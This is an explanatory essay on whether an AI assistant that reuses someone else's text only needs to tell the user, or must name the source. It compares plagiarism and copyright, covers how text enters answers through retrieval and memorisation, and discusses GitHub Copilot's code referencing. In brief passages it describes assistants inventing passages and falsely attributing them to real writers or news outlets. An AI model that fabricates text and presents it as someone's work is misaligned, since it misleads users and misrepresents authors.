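# Whether disclosure alone makes an AI's reuse of others' text acceptable

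## What counts as reuse, and who is owed something

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing to predict the next words and use those predictions to write answers. Most of their output matches no single source. Sometimes, though, an answer contains a passage someone else wrote, either because the user asked for it or because the model reproduced it without a request for it.

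People disagree about what an AI assistant should do when its answer would reuse someone else's text. Some think it only needs to tell the user that the words come from existing work. Others want it to name the source as well, keep the extract short, or use its own wording, and some want it to decline. Universities, newsrooms, courts and AI companies all have relevant rules, which differ largely because they protect different people from different things.

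### One request, five replies

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the closing three paragraphs of a recent magazine essay, to put in a newsletter. The user did not write the essay and has no arrangement with the magazine, and the newsletter's subscribers will see only what the user pastes in. The assistant might send back:

- the three paragraphs and nothing else;
- the three paragraphs with the line "this is from an existing essay";
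- the three paragraphs with the essay's author and title;
- a summary of how the essay ends, with a link to it;
- a refusal.

The paragraphs are a *verbatim reproduction*, output that repeats its source word for word, whatever label comes with them. A *summary* gives the gist of the ending in fewer words and new sentences. *Close paraphrase* falls between the two. It rewords the source but keeps its sentence structure or sequence, and an assistant that tries to summarise three paragraphs in three paragraphs can easily produce it. Close paraphrase done by swapping words is called patchwriting. In *Automated plagiarism*, Martin (2026) credits the idea to a 1999 book by Howard, who thought teachers should treat patchwriting as part of learning rather than as cheating.

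The labels need separating too. The line "this is from an existing essay" is *disclosure*: the assistant tells the user that some or all of the text comes from existing work, and may leave it at that. *Attribution* names the author or work from which the particular words or ideas came. *Permission* is the rights holder's consent to the use, usually in the form of a licence. None of the five replies includes permission, because it is not the assistant's to give. (The advice on how to get it in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Can I Use Someone Else's Work?* begins "You can ask for it.")

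Disclosure adds little in this example, because someone who asks for the ending of an essay already knows that it comes from an essay. The notice is at most a reminder. It matters more when the user asks for three closing paragraphs on the essay's subject and the assistant reproduces the essay's own. Without a notice, that user would think the assistant had written them. Both kinds of request happen, and an argument about disclosure may work for only one of them.

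### Two different wrongs

*Plagiarism* is the use of another person's words or ideas without due credit. It breaches professional or university norms, but Friedmann (2026), following the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, points out in *Great Disappearance Acts* that it is neither a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue) nor a crime. Some definitions do have official force. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Plagiarism*, 2024), which governs US research with Public Health Service funding, includes unattributed copying of sentences and paragraphs that "materially misleads the reader" about the author's contribution, but excludes stock phrases for a commonly used method.

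*Copyright infringement* is copying protected expression without permission or a legal exception, such as fair use in the US, whether or not the copier credits the source.

Either wrong can occur without the other. Suppose the user had lifted a page from a novel whose author died in 1870. Copyright typically runs out seventy years after the author's death, so nobody could sue, and yet subscribers who took the page for the user's own work would be mistaken about who wrote it. Martin's example is a playwright who copies dialogue from Shakespeare and does not mention him. (The exception is a line like "To be, or not to be", which the audience will recognise anyway.)

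Disclosure did not protect Free Republic, a conservative web forum, from a copyright claim. The site let its members post whole articles from the Los Angeles Times and the Washington Post and comment underneath. It argued that the posts helped people discuss how the media portray the news, a defence that makes sense only if readers knew whose news it was. According to an account on downes.ca, the reposts even carried a standard notice that the works were under copyright and that the site was relying on fair use. *Newspapers win online copyright infringement case*, a report from the time by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, says the federal district court in Los Angeles held in *Los Angeles Times v. Free Republic* (2000) that the posting infringed the newspapers' copyrights. Both papers offered the current day's edition free online and charged for older articles.

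Milligan library's *Copyright Decision Tree* tells students that attribution avoids plagiarism but not copyright infringement. Avoiding infringement requires permission, unless an exception applies, and permission does not avoid plagiarism. For example, a person who writes for an essay mill agrees to the deal and takes the money, but, as Martin observes, nobody thinks this makes it acceptable for the student to hand in the essay. Lemley and Ouellette, in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* (2025), also distinguish plagiarism from infringement, and add bad scholarly practice as a third harm.

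Another difference is that copyright protects only expression, while a norm against plagiarism can extend to ideas. Summarizing the essay's ending without linking to it or naming its author would probably not infringe copyright, but it could still be plagiarism if the closing argument were distinctive enough that people would expect it to be credited.

### How the words get into the answer

What an assistant can truthfully tell the user depends on where the words came from. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's training data from its input context, which is the text the model has available as it answers. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) further distinguishes input text that came from the user from input text that came from a search.

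*Supplied text* is whatever the user pastes or uploads. If the user pastes in the whole essay and asks for the last three paragraphs, the model copies them from its input. Because the user had the source, Earp and colleagues put most of the blame for any missing credit on the user.

*Retrieved text* comes from a search that the assistant runs while answering. Friedmann describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation. Software converts the user's question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of passages in a database. It adds the closest passages to the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to prioritize those passages, and the model writes its answer from that input. A question about the causes of climate change might bring in a paper on greenhouse gases, a news story about deforestation and a government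 report on industrial emissions, and the user gets a single sentence that draws on all three.

Because the system retrieved each passage from a source, it can in principle cite that source. Earp and colleagues therefore regard a missing citation here as a fault that better design or a more careful user could correct. Listing sources is not always enough, though. Friedmann coins the term "semi-plagiarism" for answers that provide sources but leave it unclear which part came from which.

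*Memorised text* is training text that a model reproduces without consulting a document when it answers. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of its training texts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its predictions) to make the right word more likely next time. This process doesn't store the texts as documents, but if a passage appears often enough, the model may learn to predict each word in turn and so reproduce the passage. Researchers test for this with prompts designed to draw training text out of a model.

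How often a text appears in training data matters a good deal. Earp and colleagues contrast the Bible, which appears so often that a model is likely to reproduce it verbatim, with an obscure paper from 1975, whose influence on any one output is faint. A model might even produce that paper's idea by chance. Wührl and colleagues describe a court dispute over song lyrics between OpenAI and GEMA, a German association of composers, lyricists and music publishers. OpenAI argued, unsuccessfully, that users are responsible for any infringement their prompts "caused".

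Memorised text looks like any other text to the user. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) points out that, because training data is opaque, users can't reliably tell a synthesis of many sources from a paraphrase of one.

The essay in the newsletter example is recent. If it came out after the model's training ended, the model cannot have memorised it, and the real closing paragraphs would have to be supplied or retrieved. Without them, an assistant trying to oblige might invent three plausible paragraphs and falsely attribute them to the essayist, which is a separate fault from copying. Publishers object to this too. Friedmann notes that when Dow Jones sued the AI search company Perplexity, one of its claims concerned invented output presented as news from its papers. Memorisation is a bigger worry in the variant where the user never asked for the essay. There, the text most likely to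 be reproduced is an older piece that many sites have reprinted.

### Who has a claim

The *user* wants a good ending for the newsletter and wants to avoid trouble. Wührl and colleagues report that AI services leave the legal and reputational risk with their users. In its terms for Copilot, for instance, Microsoft rejects responsibility for any infringement that users commit with the outputs, although it offers to cover the legal fees of its enterprise clients. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, statutory damages can reach $30,000 for each work infringed, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. So it seems fair that the user should know, before sending the newsletter, that someone else wrote the paragraphs, and preferably who.

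The *author* may want credit. Earp and colleagues count two wrongs when a writer reuses work without credit, even by accident: the writer gains unearned credit, and the original author loses credit they had earned. The author may also want to decide whether the paragraphs appear in the newsletter, and to be paid if they do. Wührl and colleagues observe that a blanket licence might meet some of the financial claims without attributing each passage, but that nobody can build a reputation as an expert on text that does not carry their name. The claim to control may belong to a publisher instead, since writers often assign their copyright to one. The essayist could then be content with a credit while the magazine objects, or the other way round.

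The author may also lose readers, since subscribers who have read the ending in the newsletter may feel no need to look up the essay. This is *substitution*, where the output serves readers in place of the original, and it can happen even when there is a link. Wührl and colleagues make the same point about search-based assistants, whose users may be satisfied with the answer and never visit the source page.

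The *later reader* is anyone who reads the newsletter and never saw the assistant's reply. This person can mainly claim a right not to be misled about who wrote the words. Friedmann, again following Posner, notes that the deception matters only when readers care about it, and few people object when a politician delivers a speechwriter's speech. Subscribers who signed up for one person's writing probably do care.

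Readers also have a practical reason to want the source named, which is that it helps them find later criticism and corrections. Earp and colleagues imagine that one scholar found an error in the obscure 1975 paper and another then repaired the argument. Readers who meet the idea with no name attached cannot find either response, and may have to rediscover the error. Likewise, if a critic has already rebutted the essay's conclusion, subscribers who do not know which essay it was will have a hard time finding out.

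In *Aspirational Attribution*, Frye (2026) questions whether authors and later readers have a right to credit. Frye treats plagiarism as essentially unattributed copying and asks what evidence there is that forbidding it does any good. Frye argues that the prospect of attribution can hardly be what keeps legal scholars writing, since most scholarship is never cited and they have jobs, tenure and promotion to write for. Frye encourages attribution but would make it voluntary. This argument about scholars looks weaker for a freelance essayist whose next commission may depend on the last byline. Even if Frye is right, the magazine's claim to control the text and the user's claim to know what is in it rest on other grounds.

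The assistant's notice goes only to the user, who might not pass it on, and it need not name anyone. The user wants to know where the text came from, the author wants credit, control and readers, and the later reader doesn't want to be misled. Which of these claims does the notice satisfy?

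## The view that telling the user is enough

The notice satisfies one claim fairly easily: the user wanted to know that someone else wrote the text, and now does. Some people think the assistant then owes nothing more to anyone. Their argument goes like this:

1. Plagiarism is wrong because it deceives someone who relies on the text being original.
2. A user who knows that the text comes from existing work has no false belief about it.
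3. What the user does next, such as publishing the text without credit, is the user's own responsibility.

If all three steps are right, the assistant can give the user the essay's closing paragraphs with the line "this is from an existing essay" and has no duty to name the essayist. The argument is only about plagiarism, not about whether the copying is legal.

### Plagiarism as concealment

The first step follows *The Little Book of Plagiarism* (2007) by Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge. The book opens with Kaavya Viswanathan, a Harvard student whose first novel repeated passages by the novelist Megan McCafferty almost word for word. Posner thinks the wrong lies in hiding the copying, and that it makes no sense to accuse people of plagiarism when they announce that they are copying. "Theft" doesn't describe the wrong well, because McCafferty and her readers still had the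 passages. It was also more than a breach of copyright, since Viswanathan would still have been a plagiarist if McCafferty's copyright had expired.

A writer can leave a source unnamed without hiding it. A parodist rarely names the work being parodied, but leaves enough clues that readers recognise it, and the parody fails if they don't. Not naming a source can also mislead people without making any difference to them. Law clerks draft most of the opinions that American judges sign. Posner doesn't call this plagiarism, because the lawyers who read the opinions know about it, and hardly anyone else would behave differently if they found out.

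So Posner adds a condition that lawyers call detrimental reliance. The false belief must matter enough to the reader that "had he known he would have acted differently", as quoted in the Complete Review's review of *The Little Book of Plagiarism*. For example, someone buys a novel full of another writer's passages when they would have preferred the other writer's book, or a teacher gives a copied essay a good mark and the honest students lose out by comparison. According to the same review, Posner may not always apply the test correctly. Posner says that ghostwritten celebrity memoirs have no victims, but readers probably expect the celebrity to have had some part in the book, and some celebrities have admitted to not even reading theirs.

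Posner defines plagiarism as "nonconsensual fraudulent copying" (quoted in PhiloBiblos' *Book Review*, 2007). The word "nonconsensual" excludes a student who buys an essay, because the student defrauds the teacher but doesn't harm the seller. Posner would rather call this a different kind of intellectual fraud.

Posner's test explains why an assistant's notice matters most to a user who did not ask for existing text. That user may well publish the essayist's ending as new, but would not do so if told where it came from.

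Frye (2016), in *Plagiarism is Not a Crime*, objects that the account is circular. Readers assume uncredited text is original only because there are rules against uncredited copying. Without the rules, they would assume nothing, and nobody could mislead them. Frye points out that expectations vary with the local rules. Newspaper readers, for example, expect the reporter to have written the sentences but not to have come up with every idea.

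If Frye is right, an AI company could easily solve the problem by announcing on its sign-up page that any answer may contain copied text. Once users had absorbed this, no individual answer would need a notice. But people can reasonably rely on a convention even if it is arbitrary. A driver who signals left and turns right misleads the driver behind, even though only convention gives the signal its meaning. As long as users expect an assistant's sentences to be newly written unless it says otherwise, an unmarked copy will mislead them. The sign-up announcement wouldn't help them much either, since they still wouldn't know which answers were copied.

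### Photocopiers, librarians and search engines

The third step, about responsibility, often comes with a comparison. Nobody blames a photocopier for what a student does with the copies, so why blame an assistant? (Anthropic's honesty principles for Claude also concern what the model itself asserts.)

Under section 108 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a library is not liable for what people copy on its unsupervised machines if the machines display a notice that copying may be subject to copyright law. The notice protects only the library. Anyone who copies more than fair use allows remains liable for the copying and for any later use of the copy. The University of Texas Libraries' *Patron use of photocopy machines and computers in the library* adds that the Copyright Office doesn't prescribe specific wording for the notice. This is about as close as American law comes to treating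 disclosure as enough. The notice doesn't identify any work or author, and it is posted before anyone decides what to copy.

The photocopier is a good comparison for supplied text. A person who puts a page on the glass knows what the page is, as does a user who pastes in an essay. But when the assistant finds the text itself, or reproduces it from training, it is more like a librarian who makes a copy on request, and section 108 demands more of the librarian:

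- The copy may include only one article from a periodical, or a small part of a longer work. Copying a whole work requires a reasonable search first, to establish that no copy is available at a fair price.
- The library can't make the copy for commercial advantage, directly or indirectly.
- The copy must carry the work's copyright notice, or a general legend if the library can't find one.
- A warning must appear at the order desk and on the order form. Unlike the sign on the photocopier, these follow a federal regulation, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Warnings of copyright for use by certain libraries and archives*.
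- The library must have had no notice that the person wants the copy for anything except private study, scholarship or research.
- The copying can't be systematic.

The newsletter request would fail at least one of these conditions, because the user has said what the paragraphs are for. A company that sells access to its assistant would also have trouble with the ban on commercial advantage. Section 108 applies only to libraries and archives, and a library that falls outside it may still have a fair use defence. But as a model of who should be responsible for what, section 108 doesn't support the view that a notice is always enough. It treats a notice as enough for someone who owns a machine that other people operate, but gives further duties to someone who makes the copy. The law does support a weaker version of the third step. The House committee report on section 108 says that a library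 which lawfully made a copy shouldn't be liable for what its user unlawfully does with it later.

A search engine seems a closer match, since many people now use assistants for the same purpose, and people don't expect a search engine to check whether its users credit what they find. But a search result links to a page that normally identifies the publication and often the author, while the line "this is from an existing essay" identifies neither. The comparison therefore works for an assistant that retrieves passages and links each one to its page, but not for one that reproduces memorised text the user never requested.

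### Frye's stronger claim

Frye would make credit voluntary, which goes further than the view that telling the user is enough. Frye's *Aspirational Attribution* responds to Lemley and Ouellette, who want students and scholars to identify and credit the sources of the words and ideas in AI-generated text.

Lemley and Ouellette object that Frye has no evidence that credit rules fail to increase scholarship. Frye admits this, but thinks the burden of proof belongs to those who defend the rules, because the rules restrict the use of ideas that would otherwise be free to everyone. Credit rules have existed in some form for at least 2,000 years, so if they did increase scholarship, Frye would expect the evidence to be easy to find.

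The effect of credit rules may be hard to measure, because that would require comparing scholars who work under them with similar scholars who don't, and it isn't obvious where to find the second group. We therefore can't conclude much either way from the lack of evidence, though it does count against confident claims that scholarship would stop without the rules. Frye also concedes that the argument can't persuade people who think authors deserve credit whatever the effects.

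The 2016 article also describes drawbacks of compulsory citation, which often sends readers to unhelpful sources and gives scholars a reason to prefer being first with an idea to expressing it well. Frye adds that authors who hold copyright already have a kind of right to credit, since they can refuse permission to anyone who won't name them. But that right doesn't help them when the copier doesn't need permission.

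Frye's best argument is that when a model produces an idea that a scholar has also published, it's hard to tell whether the idea is the scholar's or conventional wisdom, which models are very good at reproducing. Frye would presume that it is conventional wisdom and that nobody owns it. The writer could search for earlier versions of every phrase, but so could any reader, so Frye doesn't see the point of requiring the writer to do it.

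This is fairly convincing for ideas but much less so for three paragraphs of an essay, because nobody would mistake several hundred words in the same order for conventional wisdom. The point about searching is weak too. If the writer searches once and gives the result, a thousand readers don't have to search, and readers who have no reason to suspect copying won't search at all.

People also disagree about whom plagiarism rules protect, and Frye thinks they mostly help the famous. In Techdirt's *Plagiarism Is Fine*, Frye argues that if the rules were going to protect disadvantaged authors, they would have done so by now. Frye has given readers permission to republish another article, *Plagiarize This Paper*, under their own names. When Christopher Sprigman reviewed that article for Jotwell, a site that recommends legal scholarship, he opened with several of Frye's sentences and then told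 readers where they came from. Sprigman separates the author's interest in credit from the reader's interest in not being fooled, and Frye can give up only the first.

A commenter on the review replied that credit matters far more to junior scholars than to senior ones. An extra citation does little for a tenured professor, but a graduate student looking for a job badly needs others not to take credit for their ideas. This seems right and is compatible with Frye's complaint that the famous get too much credit.

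Frye's argument only partly supports the view that a notice is enough. If reliance is circular and credit is voluntary, it's hard to see why the assistant would owe the user even a notice. Someone who thinks the assistant owes a notice and nothing more has to rely on Posner's account and reject Frye's criticism of it. They can still take from Frye a reason not to demand a named source for ideas that are common property.

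### A product that tells the user

Frye suggested in 2016 that software might make compulsory citation unnecessary by automatically finding references for any text. Something similar now exists for computer code. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a site where programmers store and share code in project folders called repositories. Its AI assistant, Copilot, suggests code as the programmer types, answers questions in a chat window and can work through whole tasks by itself.

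According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), Copilot began letting programmers block suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code in June of that year, but this didn't suit everyone. GitHub (2023) then announced a private test of "code referencing", which shows the programmer where the matching code appears. ITPro's *GitHub debuts Copilot tool making it easier to give credit to developers* quotes the company's reasons, including that some programmers want to learn from other people's code and others want to give or receive credit.

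According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code (roughly the length of 25 English words) with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. The programmer chooses in advance how Copilot handles a match. Under "Block", GitHub says, most Copilot products don't show suggestions that match or nearly match public code. Under "Allow", Copilot shows the suggestion and records the match if the programmer accepts it.

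The record includes a link to each matching file and the name of its licence, if the software found one. GitHub's instructions show that programmers may have to search for this record. In Visual Studio Code, they open a panel and select the log of code references. In the JetBrains editors, they open a general log file and search it for the right heading. The disclosure is easier to notice in Copilot's chat, where a line about similar code appears with the answer and links to the details.

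The instructions suggest trying the feature on FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces multiples of three with "Fizz" and multiples of five with "Buzz". A sample log lists two matching files, one for which the software found no licence and one under GPL-3.0, which generally requires anyone who distributes a program based on the code to share its source code on the same terms. The programmer knows that similar code exists in two places, but not whether the model learned it from either of them. Frye's problem of the common idea arises here too, because so many students have written FizzBuzz that it makes little sense to ask whose it is. A match for a long and unusual piece of code would be much better evidence of copying.

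GitHub reports that matches typically occur in less than one percent of suggestions. Even at half a percent, a programmer who saw 200 suggestions a day would get about one match a day. The rate also counts only matches found in the search index, which leaves out private repositories and everything outside GitHub, and updates only every few months. Copilot also doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered.

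Code referencing gives the user much more than "this is from existing work", since it points to particular files. It still follows the third step of the argument, because the programmer decides whether to credit the code, remove it or do neither. But GitHub doesn't treat the notice as sufficient in its own contracts. When it announced the general release, GitHub said it would extend its legal protection to business customers who use code referencing if they comply with the licences the feature cites.

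The newest version relies even more on the notice. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) says that the agent, which works unsupervised in the background, can't block matches. Even if a company has chosen "Block", the agent uses the matching code and highlights it in its session log, so the notice is useful only if somebody reads the log.

### What a notice leaves out

Most text doesn't come with anything as precise as a link to a file. An assistant might only say "this may resemble existing text". A user can't tell from that which sentences to worry about or how likely the problem is. If the assistant adds the warning to every answer, users will soon stop reading it.

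Generic warnings can misinform people. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Does the U.S. Copyright Office Require Libraries to Lie to Users* (2023) argues that the warning that libraries must give when they make copies implies that users have narrower fair use rights in those copies than in others. Section 108 explicitly leaves fair use unchanged.

People who think telling is enough can answer that a vague notice doesn't count as telling. On Posner's account, the notice has to correct the false belief that affects what the user does. A notice like "The second paragraph is nearly word for word from an existing essay" does that without naming anyone. The user can cut the paragraph, rewrite it or search for its source. If the assistant only suspects copying, it can say so, which is still better than silence. This is a good reply, but it makes the view depend on how much the assistant can find out about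 its own copying.

Naming a source doesn't always show readers which words were copied. Kaminer, in *The Little Book of Plagiarism*, a review of Posner's book, recalls the defence of the novelist Ian McEwan, who had borrowed sentences from a memoir by Lucilla Andrews for *Atonement*. McEwan's supporters stressed that he had acknowledged a general debt to Andrews, but this didn't tell readers which sentences were hers. The popular historians Stephen Ambrose and Doris Kearns Goodwin footnoted passages they copied but left out the quotation marks. Posner (2003), in *The Truth about Plagiarism*, thought these among the least serious cases, partly because the footnotes made the copying easy to detect. Readers who didn't check the footnoted books would still have thought the sentences were the historians' own.

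Disclosure is harder to defend to the essayist, who never agreed to this arrangement between the assistant and the user. Lemley and Ouellette make the related point that when scholars disclose that they used AI, this is unlikely to satisfy the people whose ideas the AI copied. The body of Frye's article *Apologia Pro Plagio Suo* came from ChatGPT, and he explains in the introduction how he assembled it. His explanation is unusually candid, but readers can't learn from it whose writing the model drew on.

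One answer, from Posner's 2003 essay, is that an author whose words are copied still has the book, whereas someone whose car is stolen has to replace it. In his view, the people who lose most are honest competitors who don't improve their reputations by copying. Another answer is that authors don't get to approve every use of their work, since people quote, summarise and parody them without asking. Where a use does require consent, it is because of copyright (programmers have sued over Copilot partly on such grounds), which the argument about plagiarism was never meant to settle. Finally, a notice is better for the author than silence, because a user who knows that the paragraphs have an author can find out who it is.

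That last point is true, but it leaves the work to a user who may have no reason to do it. Posner's own book also makes it hard to say that the author loses nothing. He discusses a University of Chicago historian who published a graduate student's book review under his own name, and says that the most direct harm was to the student, who could have used the credit in an academic career. He adds that naming the student as co-author would have repaired that harm, but that readers would still have given the review more authority than it deserved. The two harms need different remedies. Telling the user "This is from an existing essay" corrects the user's false belief but gives the essayist no credit, and lost credit is one of the two wrongs that Earp and colleagues count.

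## The view that the source must be named: academic and journalistic norms

Earp and colleagues arrive at the two wrongs through an imagined case in which everyone acts in good faith. A researcher types fragments of a half-formed argument into ChatGPT and gets back a clear paragraph. It seems to say what they were trying to say, so they edit it lightly and put it in their paper. But the order and flow of its ideas closely match those of Smith (1975), a forgotten article in the model's training data. The researcher has never heard of Smith and the model doesn't mention her, so the paper doesn't cite her.

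Earp and colleagues don't think the researcher has plagiarised in the conventional sense, because nobody can cite a source they don't know exists. They compare the case to a "perpetratorless crime". Smith has still lost the credit for her ideas, and people who think an assistant must name its sources see this as the wrong that disclosure alone can't put right.

### What disclosure can't do for Smith

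Suppose the researcher's paper includes an appendix with every prompt, ChatGPT's unedited output, and a marked-up copy showing each later edit. Earp and colleagues think this would deal with the unearned credit, since readers could see what the researcher had contributed. It wouldn't restore the credit Smith lost, because even a complete record of the conversation wouldn't contain Smith's name.

In this kind of disclosure, the researcher tells readers about a tool, while in a notice the assistant tells the user about the text. A notice like "this paragraph closely follows an existing article" would be more useful to Smith, because the researcher would at least know there was an author to look for. But Smith would get credit only if the researcher then found and cited her.

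The full record also has practical problems. A day's work on a paper can involve hundreds of prompts, which few readers would want to read. Some may contain private information, and researchers might think less freely if they knew others would read the whole exchange. Including only the final prompts would hide much of the work, because the skill often lies in steering the model over many attempts. Earp and colleagues instead suggest a short statement that ChatGPT drafted parts of the paper and that its training data may have included similar published work. They admit that this doesn't credit Smith any more than the long record does.

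To explain why lost credit matters, Earp and colleagues rely on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic justice, which concerns fairness to people as sources of knowledge. Other scholars take up Smith's ideas without recognizing them as hers. Credit also affects who gets hired, promoted and funded, although Smith may have little to lose there if she retired long ago.

Omitting Smith's name also harms readers, who could have used it to find the published criticism of her idea. In the example, García (1978) found the error in her article and Müller (1981) repaired the argument. Smith can't excuse this harm by saying she doesn't mind going uncredited.

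Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, make the same point more generally. Citations place a claim within existing research, which allows other people to scrutinise it. Radu and Rocher also worry that careless authors cite famous people and overlook the original source, which does most harm to groups whose work is already cited less than it deserves. Frye also complains that credit goes to the famous, but he wants to make citation voluntary, whereas Radu and Rocher want people to cite more carefully. Their remedy seems better suited to the problem, since obscure authors are unlikely to get more credit if nobody has to cite them.

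### Forgotten sources

People lost track of their sources long before AI. In *cryptomnesia*, someone remembers an idea but forgets having come across it, and so believes it is their own. They haven't lied to anyone, but both wrongs still occur.

The researcher in the Smith case never read Smith's article, so can't have forgotten it. Earp and colleagues therefore offer a closer comparison, in which the researcher discusses the argument with a senior colleague who read the article decades ago and no longer remembers it. The colleague's advice leads the researcher to Smith's idea. The researcher can thank the colleague in the paper, but Smith still gets no credit.

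The comparison is good, but it can also work against the argument. Academics have always picked up ideas from colleagues in this way, and they don't usually expect each other to find out what a helpful colleague read in 1975. It isn't clear why they should expect more when the help comes from ChatGPT.

Earp and colleagues point to two differences. The first is scale, since what used to happen occasionally by accident in conversation could become a regular part of writing papers. The second is that nobody can sensibly blame a language model, whereas a colleague who presents Smith's idea as their own may deserve some of the blame. They call this a responsibility gap, a term from Matthias (2004) for harm with no obvious person to blame.

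Scale seems the more convincing difference. A colleague advises a limited number of people over a career, while a popular model helps millions and may give many of them the same uncredited idea. The responsibility gap looks narrower than the term suggests, because a company chose to release a model that doesn't identify its sources, and a researcher who knows about the problem can choose whether to check the output. Earp and colleagues accept that users may be partly responsible, and suggest that developers may have a duty to improve attribution.

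AI can also cause ordinary cryptomnesia. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) describes an experiment that tested people's memories a week after they had worked with an AI. They often misremembered whether particular ideas or sentences had come from them or the AI, and they made the most mistakes when the work mixed both. A researcher who writes the AI statement on the day of submission, months after drafting, may therefore get it wrong unintentionally. The same presumably applies to an assistant's notice about a source. A user who doesn't copy the author's name into the draft straight away may later mistake the passage for their own.

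*Provenance Anxiety* (2025), a critical essay about the Smith argument, objects that Earp and colleagues don't distinguish between an AI that replaces a writer and one that extends what the writer can do. Someone who guides the model carefully contributes more than someone who accepts its first answer, so this distinction affects how much credit the researcher deserves, but not how much Smith deserves. The essay also notes that Earp and colleagues acknowledge using language models to write their article. That disclosure follows their own recommendation, but by their own argument it wouldn't credit any Smith whose ideas had ended up in the article.

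### A duty to look

Lemley and Ouellette also think that disclosure falls short, but they define the failure more carefully, distinguishing three harms that they want handled by different rules. Copyright protects the economic incentive to create work. Plagiarism norms protect honesty about where material came from. Norms of good scholarship, such as checking claims and knowing the relevant literature, protect the quality of the work.

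Poor scholarship can occur without either of the other two. If an assistant supplies the reference to Smith and the researcher cites it without opening the article, Smith gets her credit but nobody has checked the claim. Martin calls a similar habit "secondary-source plagiarism": a writer copies references from someone else's paper without reading the works or crediting the paper that listed them. (Martin wonders how many biologists who cite *On the Origin of Species* have looked at it.)

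A source's name in an assistant's answer is best seen as something for the user to follow up, if the source exists. The user still has to read it, and may find that it doesn't support the sentence that cites it or that it was itself summarising someone else's work.

Lemley and Ouellette argue that disclosing AI use isn't enough, partly because the sources go uncredited and partly because a disclosure rule treats very different uses alike. A student who asks an AI to correct typos and a student whose AI composed the thesis and most of the text could both truthfully write "I used AI". A more detailed statement, such as one explaining which paragraphs the AI drafted, would distinguish these cases but still wouldn't credit anyone.

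They ask instead for "a good-faith effort to find the underlying sources", as Lemley and Ouellette put it in their abstract. A writer can fulfil this duty to look without finding anything. That makes it much easier to defend than a duty to credit every source, which the researcher in the Smith case couldn't have met. Earp and colleagues suggest some ways to look: plagiarism-detection software, an ordinary literature review, or an AI search tool that compares the passage with published research. If the researcher does all this and Smith's article doesn't turn up, it's hard to see what more anyone could ask of them. But Smith still goes uncredited, so even following this view conscientiously can't guarantee the credit it is meant to protect.

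Lemley and Ouellette place the duty to name the source on the writer. Martin notes that they seem to assume only humans can plagiarise, and suggests that it can be useful to think of the model as a plagiarist too, like a speechwriter who copies from someone else's speech. We would expect the speechwriter to admit the copying and name the source, because the politician who delivers the speech may not know about the copying and can't credit an unknown source. The comparison has limits, since a model, unlike a speechwriter, may be unable to identify what it copied. It works best for retrieved text, where the source's name is in the document the assistant has just fetched.

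Lemley and Ouellette think that universities and other professional communities, not the law, should enforce these norms. They are concerned mainly with academic work, where credit is essential. Perhaps an assistant doesn't owe the name of a source to someone who wants a birthday toast, but it often can't tell where the text will end up, and a user can delete a name much more easily than discover one. That seems a good reason to name the source by default whenever the assistant knows it, even though many users won't need it.

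### Common knowledge and coincidence

Much of what a model writes doesn't belong to anyone. Frye would presume this of any idea a model produces. Earp and colleagues concede that a good deal of output is generic, and academic norms have always allowed for common knowledge. Martin points out that someone writing about evolutionary theory doesn't have to cite Darwin or Wallace, but does have to credit a specific finding from a recent paper. Teddi Fishman's 2009 definition of plagiarism, which Talisman discusses in *How to Plagiarize*, similarly applies only if the words or ideas belong to an identifiable source and the audience expects original work.

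This objection narrows the duty to name sources but doesn't remove it. An assistant doesn't need to name anyone when it explains natural selection, but it does need to name Smith when it gives Smith's unusual argument in Smith's order. Some cases in between will be hard, but scholars already face the same ones when they decide what to cite.

Coincidence is harder to judge, since a model might have produced Smith's idea even if she had never written her article. Earp and colleagues admit that this "significantly complicates" the question of whether anyone has wronged her. They contrast her article with Jones (2005), an imaginary paper that is well known in a small field. The model was probably trained on many discussions of Jones's paper, so an output with the same core idea probably derives partly from Jones's work. Smith's link to any particular output is much weaker.

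That is a problem for an argument that starts with Smith. On this account, authors are entitled to credit because their work helped cause the output. But the obscure authors who seem most in need of protection are also the least likely to have had a noticeable effect on the model. If credit depends on causal influence, Jones has a good claim to it, but Smith may not.

*Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025) is a blog post about a short *Nature Machine Intelligence* article that makes the provenance argument. The post argues that academic citations mostly record who published an idea first, and that academics have never made much effort to record who influenced whom. Researchers thank colleagues for helpful discussions, but nobody lists those thanks on a CV. The post's example is Yang–Mills theory in physics. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli seems to have had the idea first and done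 most of the key calculations, but he didn't publish because he didn't think the theory could describe the real world. There is some evidence that Yang had read a letter from Pauli about it, but the theory is named after Yang and Mills because they published it.

If citations are meant to credit whoever published an idea first, a researcher who independently rediscovers a published result should still cite the first publication. On this view, Smith has a claim to credit whether or not the model learned anything from her article. This duty is also more practical, because the researcher or the assistant can search the literature for earlier versions of the idea without working out which training texts influenced the model.

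The first publication of an idea may not be the source a model copied. Suppose a model reproduces a page from a 1990 textbook that explains Smith's argument. Smith can be credited with the idea because she published it first, but the textbook's author wrote the words, and anyone who copies words has to name the text that contains them. Coincidence also can't plausibly explain a whole page of identical text, so the objection has little force for verbatim reproduction.

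Not everyone accepts that priority should come first. One reader replied to the blog post that science has better reasons to track where ideas came from, since people follow references back to understand an idea. Another said that citations should mainly give readers the background they need, and preferred to cite clear review articles. Both would probably want the assistant to name a source, though they might disagree with Smith about which one. The argument about lost criticism also still holds against the coincidence objection. If Smith's argument contains an error, so does an identical argument that a model produced by chance, and García's paper explains what is wrong with both.

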